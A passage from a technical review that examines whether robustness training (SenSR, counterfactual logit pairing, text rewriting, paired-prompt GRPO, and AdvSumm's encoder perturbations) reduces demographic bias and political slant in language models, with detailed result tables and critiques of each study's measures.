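$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,W(P,P_n)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

$P_n$ is the training data, and $W$ is a Wasserstein distance that uses $d^2$ as the cost of moving an input and forbids any change of label. In practice, the algorithm moves each training example $x_i$ to

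$$x_i^*=\arg\max_x\;\left[L(\theta,x,y_i)-\lambda\,d(x,x_i)^2\right]$$

and updates the model on $x_i^*$ with the original label. The number $\lambda$ is a price for movement. It rises when the average movement exceeds the budget $\epsilon$ and falls when there is budget to spare.

This solves the problem with the toxicity score $s=2c+g-1$ from the section on small perturbations, because the adversary can change the identity word $g$ without penalty but incurs a penalty for changing the hostile content $c$.

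Yurochkin and colleagues trained a small network to tell positive words such as "smart" from negative ones such as "anxiety", then gave it people's names, which should all get the same score. The race gap is the difference in average score between names typical of white people and names typical of African American people. The cuisine gap is the difference in score between "Let's go get Italian food" and the same sentence about Mexican food.

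| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust to arbitrary perturbations | 94 | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Sensitive directions deleted from inputs | 94 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, directions from a list of baby names | 94 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, directions from the test names | 93 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

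The second row is good evidence for step 4 of the original argument. The method in that row cut the three gaps by 45% to 75% using an ordinary distance and no information about names, but it still left a race gap about thirteen times as large as SenSR's.

The last row shows the opposite problem. When the researchers took the sensitive directions from the same names used in the test, the gaps between names almost vanished, but the cuisine gap was nearly five times as large as with the broader list. They call this "fairness over-fitting".

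On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000, changing "husband" to "wife" left the prediction the same for 84.8% of people after ordinary training and 93.4% after SenSR. SenSR also reduced the gender gap in true-positive rates from 0.179 to 0.068 and the race gap from 0.089 to 0.055. Balanced accuracy, which gives high and low earners equal weight, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. Adversarial debiasing reduced the gender gap almost as much, to 0.082, but made predictions more sensitive to the husband–wife swap than ordinary training did.

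Yurochkin and colleagues prove that SenSR finds an individually fair model if the class of models contains one that is both fair and accurate. Most of the error terms in the proof shrink as the training data grow, but the term that reflects mistakes in the chosen distance shrinks only if that distance becomes more accurate.

### Pairing each comment with its swapped copy

For text, a developer can list identity words and swap them directly. Garg and colleagues, whose definition of counterfactual fairness the first section gave, trained toxicity classifiers with a method called counterfactual logit pairing (CLP):

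$$\sum_{x} L(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\in\Phi(x)}\left|g(x)-g(x')\right|$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises any difference between the model's scores for a comment and for a copy with a different identity word. The score $g$ is the model's output before it is converted to a probability. A larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger.

They compared CLP with two simpler methods. Augmentation adds the swapped copies to the training data with the original labels, and "blindness" replaces every identity word with the same placeholder. They trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity words and holding out others to test whether the benefit extended to them. The swap gap below is the average change in predicted probability when one identity word replaces another in a harmless comment. The last two columns give the average difference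 between identity groups in true-negative and true-positive rates. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Method | Swap gap, training words | Swap gap, held-out words | True-negative gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| CLP, $\lambda=0.05$ | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
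| CLP, $\lambda=5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

The strong version of CLP nearly eliminated the swap gap for the 35 identity words it trained on, but reduced it by only about 16% for the held-out words. The model did not learn to ignore identity in general, which counts against the hope that robustness training will remove biases nobody listed in advance.

Strong CLP halved the gap between groups in how often the classifier correctly passed harmless comments, but the gap in how often it caught toxic ones grew by about a third. Mild CLP did better overall, narrowing both group gaps and halving the swap gap. None of the methods noticeably changed how well the classifier ranked toxic comments above harmless ones overall.

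A model can treat two groups identically and still treat both badly. Blindness gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a 61% probability of being toxic, so a classifier with a 50% cut-off would wrongly flag both. Strong CLP gave both sentences a probability of 14%.

Swapping the identity word should sometimes change the label, as with the insult "That's so gay". Garg and colleagues expected such cases to be rarer among harmless comments, so they tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments. The swap gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the model had learned nearly the same internal representation for all the identity words and so could no longer distinguish them in any context. Among 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model caught and strong CLP missed, the researchers judged that changing the identity word would have changed the correct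 label in 27.

### Rewriting the training text

Simple word swaps often produce bad English. One tool that Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) tested in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* turned "kiss her friends cheek" into "kiss him friends cheek". To get better rewrites, they paid 524 crowdworkers to change the gender, race or age of a person in 98,583 passages while keeping the rest of the meaning. About 70% of the rewrites in the resulting dataset, PANDA, concern gender.

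The researchers then trained BART to do the rewriting automatically. Given a passage, a target attribute and a word that refers to a person, the model changes all references to that person to match the attribute. On average, its rewrites were 5.2 word edits away from the human ones, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for two rule-based tools. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a lighter approach, in which a language model picks the most natural replacement from a list, for example changing "young researcher" to "senior researcher".

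Qian and colleagues used their rewriter to define the fairscore, which is the share of a classifier's predictions that change after rewriting:

$$\text{fairscore}=\frac{\left|\{x\in X: f(x)\neq f(\tilde{x})\}\right|}{|X|}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the rewritten version of the text $x$. A lower fairscore is better, despite the name. A classifier that changes its answer on 30 of 1,000 texts has a fairscore of 3%.

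They also pre-trained a language model, FairBERTa, on rewritten text and compared it with RoBERTa, a model of the same design trained on the original text. They made the comparison with 3 and with 16 gigabytes of text.

| Test | 3 GB: RoBERTa → FairBERTa | 16 GB: RoBERTa → FairBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias (lower is better) | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.27 → 0.24 |
| Word- and sentence-association tests showing significant bias, out of 32 | 13 → 11 | 17 → 11 |
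| CrowS-Pairs (50 is best) | 56.1 → 56.0 | 54.3 → 56.2 |

HolisticBias compares the probabilities a model assigns to similar sentences about different groups. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than a less stereotyped one. FairBERTa improved on the first two tests, but on CrowS-Pairs it did no better with the smaller corpus and slightly worse with the larger one. Its score for age stereotypes went from 49.4, close to the ideal of 50, to 60.9. These results fit the conference version of Qian and colleagues' paper, which calls such models "typically more fair", better than the preprint, which calls them "more fair".

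They also report that fine-tuning on rewritten versions of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, reduced demographic bias without lowering accuracy. That improvement is easier to achieve on the fairscore because the same rewriter produces both the training texts and the test. Garg and colleagues' results on held-out words show that gains can be smaller on changes that training did not include.

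Rewriting can also make a passage factually wrong. In one passage about a medieval battle between the English and the Scots, both the crowdworker and the model changed Scottish soldiers to Black soldiers. The researchers audited 300 passages and estimated that 5.7% of the data contained factual changes on sensitive matters, some of them offensive.

### What a word swap leaves in place

All the text methods so far recognise a group by the words that name it. Under Garg and colleagues' definition, a comment with no listed word has no swapped copies, so any classifier automatically satisfies the definition for that comment. A harmless post in African American English may contain no listed word. A classifier could therefore have a swap gap of zero and still flag posts in that dialect too often, which is the bias Sap, Card and colleagues found.

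Occupations are another example. Qian and colleagues leave words such as "doctor" unchanged when they rewrite "he" as "she", so that the training text no longer links doctors with men. That weakens the association, but a classifier can still base a decision on the occupation itself. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example beyond text: postcodes can reveal ethnicity even when a model never receives it as an input.

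A model can pass a swap test and still have a large gap in accuracy between groups of qualified people. Suppose a CV screener accepts every able applicant except those with a career break, and 5% of able men and 30% of able women have had one. Swapping "he" and "she" never changes a decision, so the screener passes the test, but its true-positive rate is 95% for men and 70% for women.

SenSR can account for some of these proxies. On Adult, Yurochkin and colleagues trained a simple model to predict gender from the other features and added that model's direction to the sensitive directions. This probably helped with the husband–wife swap, since neither word was a sensitive direction. But finding such a direction requires gender labels. The direction may also include information relevant to the task, a risk that is clear from Parikh and colleagues' analysis of real group differences.

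### When does invariance give equal error rates?

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the answer depends on how the data came about. They call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to an attribute $Z$ if

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z, z'$$

where $X(z)$ is the input that would have existed had $Z$ been $z$. This demands more than a word swap. If a different gender would have led someone to write about other topics or to have no career break, $X(z)$ includes those changes too.

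They prove that invariance has different consequences in different causal settings:

| How the data arose | Invariance implies |
|---|---|
| The label shapes the text | Equalised odds |
| The text shapes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the attribute | Demographic parity |
| The text shapes the label, and the link between label and attribute is spurious and comes only from how the sample was selected | Equalised odds |

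A film review belongs in the first row because the author's star rating shapes what they write. An invariant predictor can use only the parts of the text that the attribute does not affect. Among reviews with the same rating, these parts have the same distribution for every value of the attribute, so the predictions do too. Helpfulness votes belong in one of the other rows because readers vote after reading the review.

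The implication holds in only one direction. The theorem also assumes that the parts of the text the attribute doesn't affect are not correlated with it for some other reason, such as a shared cause.

Toxicity labels resemble helpfulness votes, because annotators assign them after reading the comment. Invariance therefore need not produce equalised odds, which may be one reason why strong CLP widened the true-positive gap. Biographies are more like film reviews, since a person's occupation shapes the text. When Pruksachatkun and colleagues added gender pairs to the synonym swaps, the gap narrowed for biographies but not for toxic comments, which fits this distinction. But two datasets are too few to confirm it, and both experiments used word swaps, which only approximate full invariance. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports that adding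 pronoun-swapped sentences cut a gender gap in accuracy from 7.2 to 0.7 percentage points, so simple swaps can sometimes equalise error rates well.

Veitch and colleagues also relate invariance to changes of population, a link the four-step argument depends on. Suppose the causal relationships and the overall share of each label stay fixed, and only the spurious link between attribute and label changes. Under conditions much like those that give equalised odds in the table, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in the new population. A non-invariant predictor might still do better, because the attribute can affect parts of the text that help predict the label in every population.

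They tested this by training BERT to predict helpfulness votes on Amazon reviews, with a spurious link between positive sentiment and the label. When they reversed the link in the test data, the ordinary model did worse than chance. Models with a penalty on differences in predictions between positive and negative reviews did much better, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. But the penalty has to suit the causal setting, so a developer needs to know both the attribute and how the labels arose. On a task where the label shapes the text, equalising predictions across all reviews made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives, while equalising them among reviews with the same label made it less sensitive.

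### When groups should be treated differently

Ignoring a person's group can be unfair. Dwork and colleagues imagine a society where the most talented students in one group go into engineering and the most talented in the other go into finance. An employer who hires from finance without regard to group will miss the most talented people in the first group.

For language models, the more common problem is that the facts differ between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* gives the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. In that paper, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. They then built eight benchmarks with 16,000 questions in total. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. One question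 is about which groups a synagogue may restrict its search to when hiring a director.

They use two scores:

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C}\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

$A$ is the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups. $B$ and $C$ are the counts of its wrong answers to questions where it should distinguish between them, and $D$ and $E$ are the counts of times it favours one group or the other when it should treat them the same. Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions where it should distinguish between the groups, and favours one group on 200 questions where it should treat them the same. Its DiffAware score is 600/1,000 = 0.60 and its CtxtAware score is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always treats the groups the same has a DiffAware score of zero.

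In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Telling models to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case and sometimes made a model withdraw a correct answer. For instance, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Encouraging models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. These models are now old, but full invariance to identity would still make a model wrong on every question that calls for a distinction between groups.

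### Training language models on paired prompts

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model ignore race and gender only where they are irrelevant. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in using "black" or "white", or "female" or "male", and used a language model to sort the pairs into three groups. In 1,737 pairs, both prompts should get the same answer, as with requests for cooking instructions. In 379, the answers should differ, as with requests for notable female or male filmmakers. In the remaining 466, the answers may be the same or different.

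The researchers started from a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on conversations that mention no people, then applied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, GRPO samples several answers (here 16), scores them with a separate reward model, and makes the better-scoring answers more likely. This improved the quality of the answers but widened the differences between demographic groups. On DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap of any method they tried.

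The reward model was part of the cause. It scored the same answer about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so that difference alone does no harm. But the reward model also scored answers higher when they were paired with the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO therefore rewarded the model for tailoring its answers to the person's group.

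Demir and colleagues tried four remedies. The one closest to ordinary perturbation robustness penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on free answers. When asked about the role of a "female change management executive", the model added gender-inclusion duties that it left out for a man. The researchers measured a difference of only 0.007 between the next-word probabilities in this example, but 0.26 between the finished answers, because small differences at each word had added up.

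Their best method compares rewards instead of words:

$$\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\right)^2+\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\right)^2$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the paired prompts, $y$ and $y'$ are the model's answers to them, $r$ is the reward, and $\tau$ swaps the identity words in an answer. The first term takes answers written for a man, rewords them for a woman, and compares their scores under the woman's prompt with the scores of the answers written for her. Because both scores use the same prompt, the reward model's general preference for one group cancels out.

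This method scored best at treating the two groups alike in free-form answers, and it kept most of the gain in quality. Three language models did the scoring. Their agreement beyond chance was only fair, though averaging over many answers reduces the noise. All four remedies slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it.

Demir and colleagues also trained on a mixture of prompts, applying the remedy only to pairs that should get the same answer. The model still used relevant demographic information in free-form answers. But it did worse than after ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions that require distinguishing between groups, and its DiscrimEval gap was just as large.

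## Does adversarial training reduce nationality errors and political slant in summaries?

In *AdvSumm*, the study behind the four-step argument, adversarial training clearly reduced the nationality error rate of BART, the only model that made many such errors, from 5.61% to 1.76%. BART's score for emotive wording in political news also fell by more than half. The evidence on political slant is much weaker, though, because that score can also fall when summaries get shorter or vaguer. Both reductions came with some loss of summary quality.

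### Perturbing the encoder's output

Words cannot change by tiny amounts, so attacks on text classifiers often try replacement words and check how the prediction changes. Gupta and colleagues consider this infeasible for a summariser, because the model has to run again for every word it generates.

They used two models, BART and Flan-T5, that each consist of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an article into lists of numbers, and the decoder generates a summary from them. Gupta and colleagues placed a component called the Perturber between the two parts, where it can alter these numbers slightly. For each training article $x$ with a reference summary $y$, training works as follows:

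1. The encoder computes the article's representation, $e_x$.
2. The decoder gives a probability to each word of the reference summary. The loss $L$ is high if these probabilities are low.
3. The Perturber moves every number in $e_x$ by $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. The decoder predicts the same reference summary from the perturbed representation, $e'_x$, and the optimiser adjusts both encoder and decoder to lower this new loss.

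The perturbation is a single FGSM step:

$$e'_x = e_x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_x}\right)$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, a value of 0.40 becomes 0.39 or 0.41. The Perturber needs the reference summary to compute the loss, so it runs only during training.

Gupta and colleagues write that $e'_x$ must lead to the worst summary of any representation within $\epsilon$. That would be true if the loss changed linearly over this small region, but otherwise a single step can miss the worst case. The algorithm in the published version also differs from the formula, and they do not explain why. It adds the gradient itself, capped at $\epsilon$, instead of $\epsilon$ times the gradient's sign. A number with a tiny gradient would then barely move, and the cap as written does not limit large negative steps.

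The Perturber contains no information about names, countries or politics. For political news, however, experts wrote neutral reference summaries, so the model learned from unslanted examples. The comparison is fair because the ordinary models trained on the same summaries, but this half of the experiment did depend on people who knew which bias to remove.

### What the nationality test measures

The test for nationality errors is Wiki-Nationality, the set of altered biographies from the first section. Ladhak and colleagues built it from the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies. They sampled 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries and counted an error whenever a summary gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text.

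The inserted names belong to real people, so BART might have been reproducing memorized facts about them. To check this, Ladhak and colleagues also inserted names from outside Wikipedia and found a similar pattern. The error rate was 32% for Vietnamese names and 26% for Chinese names, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French names. The error rate also depended on the rest of the biography. For European names, it was 21% in Asian and African biographies and 6% in American and European ones.

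They also found that models that copied more of the article tended to make fewer errors. The table gives the average length of the passages each model copied, in tokens (words or parts of words), and the model's error rate, in per cent, by the origin of the new name.

| Model | Copied length | Asian | European | African | American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all parameters trained | 2.05 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
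| BART, adapter only | 1.72 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| BART, last layer only | 4.67 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| PEGASUS, all parameters trained | 8.53 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

PEGASUS, another summarisation model, copied passages about four times as long as those BART copied. A model that copies "a former athlete from France" will not change the athlete's nationality to Japanese. But PEGASUS also associated names with nationalities less strongly than BART before it was trained to summarise, so copying may not explain the whole difference.

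The adapter result shows that errors can fall without more copying. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters. Training only these parameters and leaving the rest of BART unchanged lowered the overall error rate from 12.87% to 6.71%, and training only the last layer lowered it to 4.55%. In both cases, the errors stayed concentrated on the same nationalities. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that correcting this imbalance may require changes to pre-training.

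### Fewer nationality errors, at some cost

Gupta and colleagues trained their models on about 204,000 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and tested them on 71,763 altered biographies. They measured summary quality with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a generated summary shares with a human-written one.

They also tried back-translation, a different kind of robustness training. They translated each article into German and back, then added the reworded article to the training data with the original summary. Error rates are in per cent.

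| Model and training | ROUGE-1 | American | Asian | African | European | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary | 43.45 | 0.84 | 13.41 | 0.92 | 7.55 | 5.61 |
| BART, back-translation | 41.91 | 1.08 | 8.69 | 1.32 | 4.75 | 3.96 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 40.02 | 0.40 | 4.42 | 0.27 | 1.96 | 1.76 |
| Flan-T5, ordinary | 39.99 | 0.03 | 2.39 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 37.86 | 0.02 | 2.33 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

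The BART results support step 4. AdvSumm lowered the error rate for every region and narrowed the gap between Asian and American names from 12.6 to 4.0 percentage points, although Asian names still led to eleven times as many errors as American ones. Back-translation also helped overall, but errors rose slightly for American and African names.

Flan-T5 had little room to improve. AdvSumm lowered its ROUGE-1 score by about two points and prevented perhaps a few dozen errors in the whole test set. The error rate for African names rose from 0.06% to 0.16%, which is probably about 15 extra errors and could be due to chance, since Gupta and colleagues report only one figure for each model. Flan-T5 without AdvSumm also matched AdvSumm-trained BART on ROUGE-1 and made less than half as many errors, so switching models would have worked better for someone choosing a summariser than making BART robust.

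Other changes to training can have effects of a similar size. Ladhak and colleagues cut BART's error rate by 65% by training only its last layer, compared with 69% for AdvSumm. The loss of summary quality was also similar, though that comparison is rough because they used ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account. Their fully trained BART made about twice as many errors with Asian names as Gupta and colleagues' ordinary BART, although both models trained on XSum. Differences in training settings, text generation or scoring can apparently change the error rate about as much as many remedies do. Gupta and colleagues did not compare AdvSumm with adapters or last-layer training.

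### Weaker stereotypes or more cautious summaries?

AdvSumm may have made BART rely less on names, but the error rate would also fall if BART copied more from the source text or mentioned nationality less often. Suppose a model mentions a nationality in 600 of 1,000 summaries and gets 60 wrong. After robustness training, it mentions one in only 200 summaries and gets 20 wrong. The error rate across all summaries drops from 6% to 2%, but the model is still wrong in 10% of the summaries that mention a nationality.

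Another possible explanation is that the summaries became more faithful to the article in general. Gupta and colleagues cite two earlier methods, FRSUM and AdvSeq, that improved faithfulness by making models more robust. More faithful summaries would still benefit people whose nationality a model would otherwise get wrong, but they would not help with biases that involve no false statement, such as mentioning one person's achievements and another's failures.

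Several checks could separate these explanations:

- Report how often each model mentions a nationality, how often it is wrong when it does, and how much it copies.
- Repeat Ladhak and colleagues' test of name associations on the trained models. If BART still predicts the stereotypical country as often as before, the association is still there.
- Count invented dates and places. If these fall as much as nationality errors do, the method probably reduces hallucination in general.
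- Measure how far a change of name moves the encoder's output. If it moves many of the numbers by much more than 0.01, the training perturbations do not cover it.

A broader test would look at which facts the model selects. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) distinguishes between bias that a summary inherits from its input and bias that the summariser adds. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) isolates the second kind by giving language models identical texts, with a balance of good and bad points, about people from different demographic groups. The researchers mask the demographic words in the summaries, then ask a model to make a decision about each person from the masked version. If the decisions differ between groups, the cause must be the selection or wording of the facts. Nobody seems to have applied this test to AdvSumm.

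### Measuring slant by counting charged words

To study political slant, Gupta and colleagues used the NeuS dataset, which Lee and colleagues collected from AllSides. This website presents left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles about the same American news event alongside a neutral summary by its own experts. The model receives the three articles and has to produce a summary similar to the experts'.

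Lee and colleagues measure slant with a lexicon in which people rated thousands of words. Valence is how positive or negative a word is, and arousal is how intense it is. The score for a generated summary $\hat{s}$, given the expert summary $s^*$, is

$$A(\hat{s})=\sum_{\substack{w\in\hat{s},\;w\notin s^*\\ v(w)>0.65\ \text{or}\ v(w)<0.35}} a(w)$$

where $v(w)$ is the valence of the word $w$ and $a(w)$ its arousal. The score ignores words that the expert also used, since a neutral report of a riot may need the word "riot". It also ignores words with a fairly neutral valence. It then adds up the arousal of the remaining words, and researchers average the result over all the summaries in the test set.

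Suppose the expert wrote "Police arrested 12 people after a riot" and the model wrote "Police arrested 12 thugs after a terrifying riot". Only "thugs" and "terrifying" would count, so if their arousal ratings were 0.8 and 0.9, the score would be 1.7. If the model had instead written "Police arrested 12 people", the score would be zero, although leaving out the riot gives readers a very different impression of the police. Because the score measures only charged wording that the model adds, it misses slanted omissions. It also does not distinguish left-wing from right-wing slant, and shorter summaries tend to score lower because it does not adjust for length.

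Lee and colleagues checked the arousal score against human judgment by showing annotators pairs of summaries and asking which was more biased. The annotators were graduate students from outside the United States who reported no leaning in American politics. The majority picked the summary with the higher score in 80% of the 50 pairs. This is good evidence that the score reflects perceived bias among the summaries they compared, but it does not show that the score still works after a training method has changed how long or how informative the summaries are.

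Their own experiments show that a calmer summary can be less accurate. They trained one version of BART to write a neutral headline before the summary, which gave an arousal score of 2.53, compared with 2.85 for a version without this step. But the headline version was also less faithful to the articles, scoring 46% compared with 58.5% on a test that compares answers to the same questions based on the summary and on the articles.

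Hallucination can also make a summary more emotionally charged. Two models designed to summarise several articles at once had high arousal scores (7.5 and 8.6) and very low faithfulness (around 22%). One of them invented angry quotations from President Trump.

### What happened to charged wording in AdvSumm

The next table gives Gupta and colleagues' results on the NeuS test set. Positive arousal comes from words with positive valence, and negative arousal from words with negative valence.

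| Model and training | $\epsilon$ | Positive arousal | Negative arousal | Sum | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary | – | 1.33 | 0.76 | 2.09 | 45.94 |
| BART, back-translation | – | 1.40 | 0.77 | 2.17 | 46.51 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 43.01 |
| Flan-T5, ordinary | – | 2.19 | 1.07 | 3.26 | 44.81 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.001 | 1.82 | 0.93 | 2.75 | 44.38 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 41.07 |
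| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 14.52 |

At $\epsilon=0.01$, which Gupta and colleagues chose for their main results, the summed score fell by 56% for BART and 74% for Flan-T5. If a typical charged word has an arousal of 0.6, each summary from ordinary BART contained three or four such words that the expert did not use, and each summary from AdvSumm-trained BART contained one or two.

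A lower arousal score need not mean less slant. At $\epsilon=0.1$, Flan-T5's summaries had the lowest arousal of all, but their ROUGE-1 fell to 14.52, so they had little in common with the experts' summaries. A smaller loss of overlap may also have contributed to the lower arousal at $\epsilon=0.01$, where ROUGE-1 fell by about three to four points. Positive and negative arousal also fell by nearly the same proportion for each model, as one would expect if the summaries had simply become shorter, though careful neutral wording could have the same result. The run at $\epsilon=0.001$ is somewhat better evidence of a real improvement, because arousal fell by 16% while ROUGE-1 dropped by only 0.4 points.

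The back-translation results count against the general claim that robustness reduces slant. Gupta and colleagues applied back-translation to BART, and the model's arousal score was slightly higher with back-translation (2.17) than without it (2.09). Training on reworded articles therefore reduced nationality errors but not charged wording. Gupta and colleagues say the hypothesis gains support because both back-translation and AdvSumm had lower arousal than Flan-T5, but back-translation should be compared with ordinary BART. If AdvSumm does reduce slant, the reason may be specific to perturbing the encoder's output.

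The figures for Flan-T5 at $\epsilon = 0.01$ are also the same in the comparison of attack strengths as in the final test results. Gupta and colleagues may therefore have chosen $\epsilon$ partly based on test results, which would make the improvement look a little larger than it would be on new articles.

The paper acknowledges two failures. In one, the model headlined a story "Trump to End DACA", where the expert wrote "Reports Say DACA Is Over". (DACA protects some undocumented immigrants who came to the United States as children.) The positive arousal score was zero, which the paper calls clearly wrong. The difference between the headlines is mild, but the model's version presents a reported decision as certain and puts Trump's name first. The score misses both changes because neither adds a charged word.

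The other failure was in the summary of a report on a shooting at a Texas church. In the AdvSumm summary, the gunman killed two people and wounded three others, but the centrist source article does not mention three wounded people. The summary also leaves out that a member of the church's volunteer security team shot the gunman, a detail that matters in American arguments about guns. Gupta and colleagues report that most of the remaining biased text comes from hallucination, but they did not measure how AdvSumm affects faithfulness in general.

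### Newer measures of slant

Later research gives more reason to doubt that arousal alone can measure slant. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, added a polarisation score to the NeuS evaluation. They trained a classifier to label articles as liberal, centrist or conservative, and the score is the probability it gives to the two partisan labels together:

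$$\text{polarisation}=P(\text{liberal})+P(\text{conservative})$$

Polarisation does not always rise with arousal. A version of BART trained to summarise single articles had an arousal of 3.16 and a polarisation of 77%, while a version trained on groups of articles had a higher arousal of 5.10 but a lower polarisation of 54%. The first version used calmer words but, according to the classifier, presented the news in a more partisan way. The classifier was trained on whole articles, so it may be less reliable on short summaries.

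Lei and Huang also had two people rate summaries of 50 events for biased wording, biased choice of information and hallucination. On a scale where 100 is best, GPT-4 scored 90 for avoiding hallucination and 79 for avoiding biased information, while Lee and colleagues' headline model scored 72 and 88. A model can therefore hallucinate less and still choose information in a more slanted way, so fewer hallucinations would not be enough to show that AdvSumm reduces slant.

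Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often summaries from 27 systems present an event through a particular interpretation, by wording, emphasis or omission. Three language models voted on whether each summary was framed, and experts checked 320 of the votes. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" votes and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had passed. If $p$ is the share of a system's summaries with a "framed" vote, its corrected rate is

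$$0.778\,p+0.163\,(1-p)$$

With $p=0.4$, for example, the corrected rate is about 41%. Smaller models, including versions of BART and Flan-T5, often had lower rates than human writers. Pastorino and Moosavi attribute much of this to poor quality, since a badly written summary may be too unclear to convey any interpretation. Framed texts also tended to be longer, although the correlation was weak (0.19). Both findings fit the suspicion that AdvSumm's summaries have lower arousal partly because they contain less information.

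Even with a perfect measure, someone would have to decide what counts as fair. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) compared 13 language models on five measures. One is whether left, right and centre get equal space in the summary, and another is whether they get the same share as in the source articles. If four of six articles lean left, one leans right and one is in the centre, a summary cannot satisfy both. The other three measures are the share of sentences with a neutral tone, the share of the articles' people and organisations that the summary mentions, and whether it keeps the articles' attitude towards them.

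No family of models did well on all five. Huang and colleagues also prompted the models to summarise fairly. This often changed the tone and the balance between viewpoints, but summaries from all three model families then mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. AdvSumm may have a similar side effect, which neither arousal nor ROUGE-1 would reveal.

A better test of AdvSumm would compare summaries of the same length, for instance by limiting ordinary BART to the length of AdvSumm's summaries. It would also include a model trained with random noise added to the encoder's output, at the same size as AdvSumm's perturbations. If random noise lowered arousal just as much, the reduction would not depend on training against the worst perturbations. Human judges who don't know which model wrote each summary could rate its wording, choice of facts and accuracy separately.

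### Does it work for current language models?

Most recent language models have only a decoder, so they have no separate encoder output for the Perturber to change. Gupta and colleagues suggest perturbing individual layers of the decoder instead, but they did not try this. Their study was published in November 2025, and nobody seems to have replicated it or extended it to decoder-only models since.

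Lei and Huang did reduce slant in a decoder-only model, Llama-2, by telling it what to look for. They gave it a map of the events in the three articles, which marks the events that several articles report and the moral judgments attached to them. Llama-2's arousal fell from 2.81 to 2.46 and its polarisation from 30.3% to 27.9%. The fall in arousal is much smaller than AdvSumm's, but ROUGE-1 rose from 42.3 to 45.1, and human judges found less biased wording, less biased information and fewer hallucinations. Shorter or vaguer summaries would not explain these improvements as easily.

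## Does a language model that answers alike under different wordings treat groups alike?

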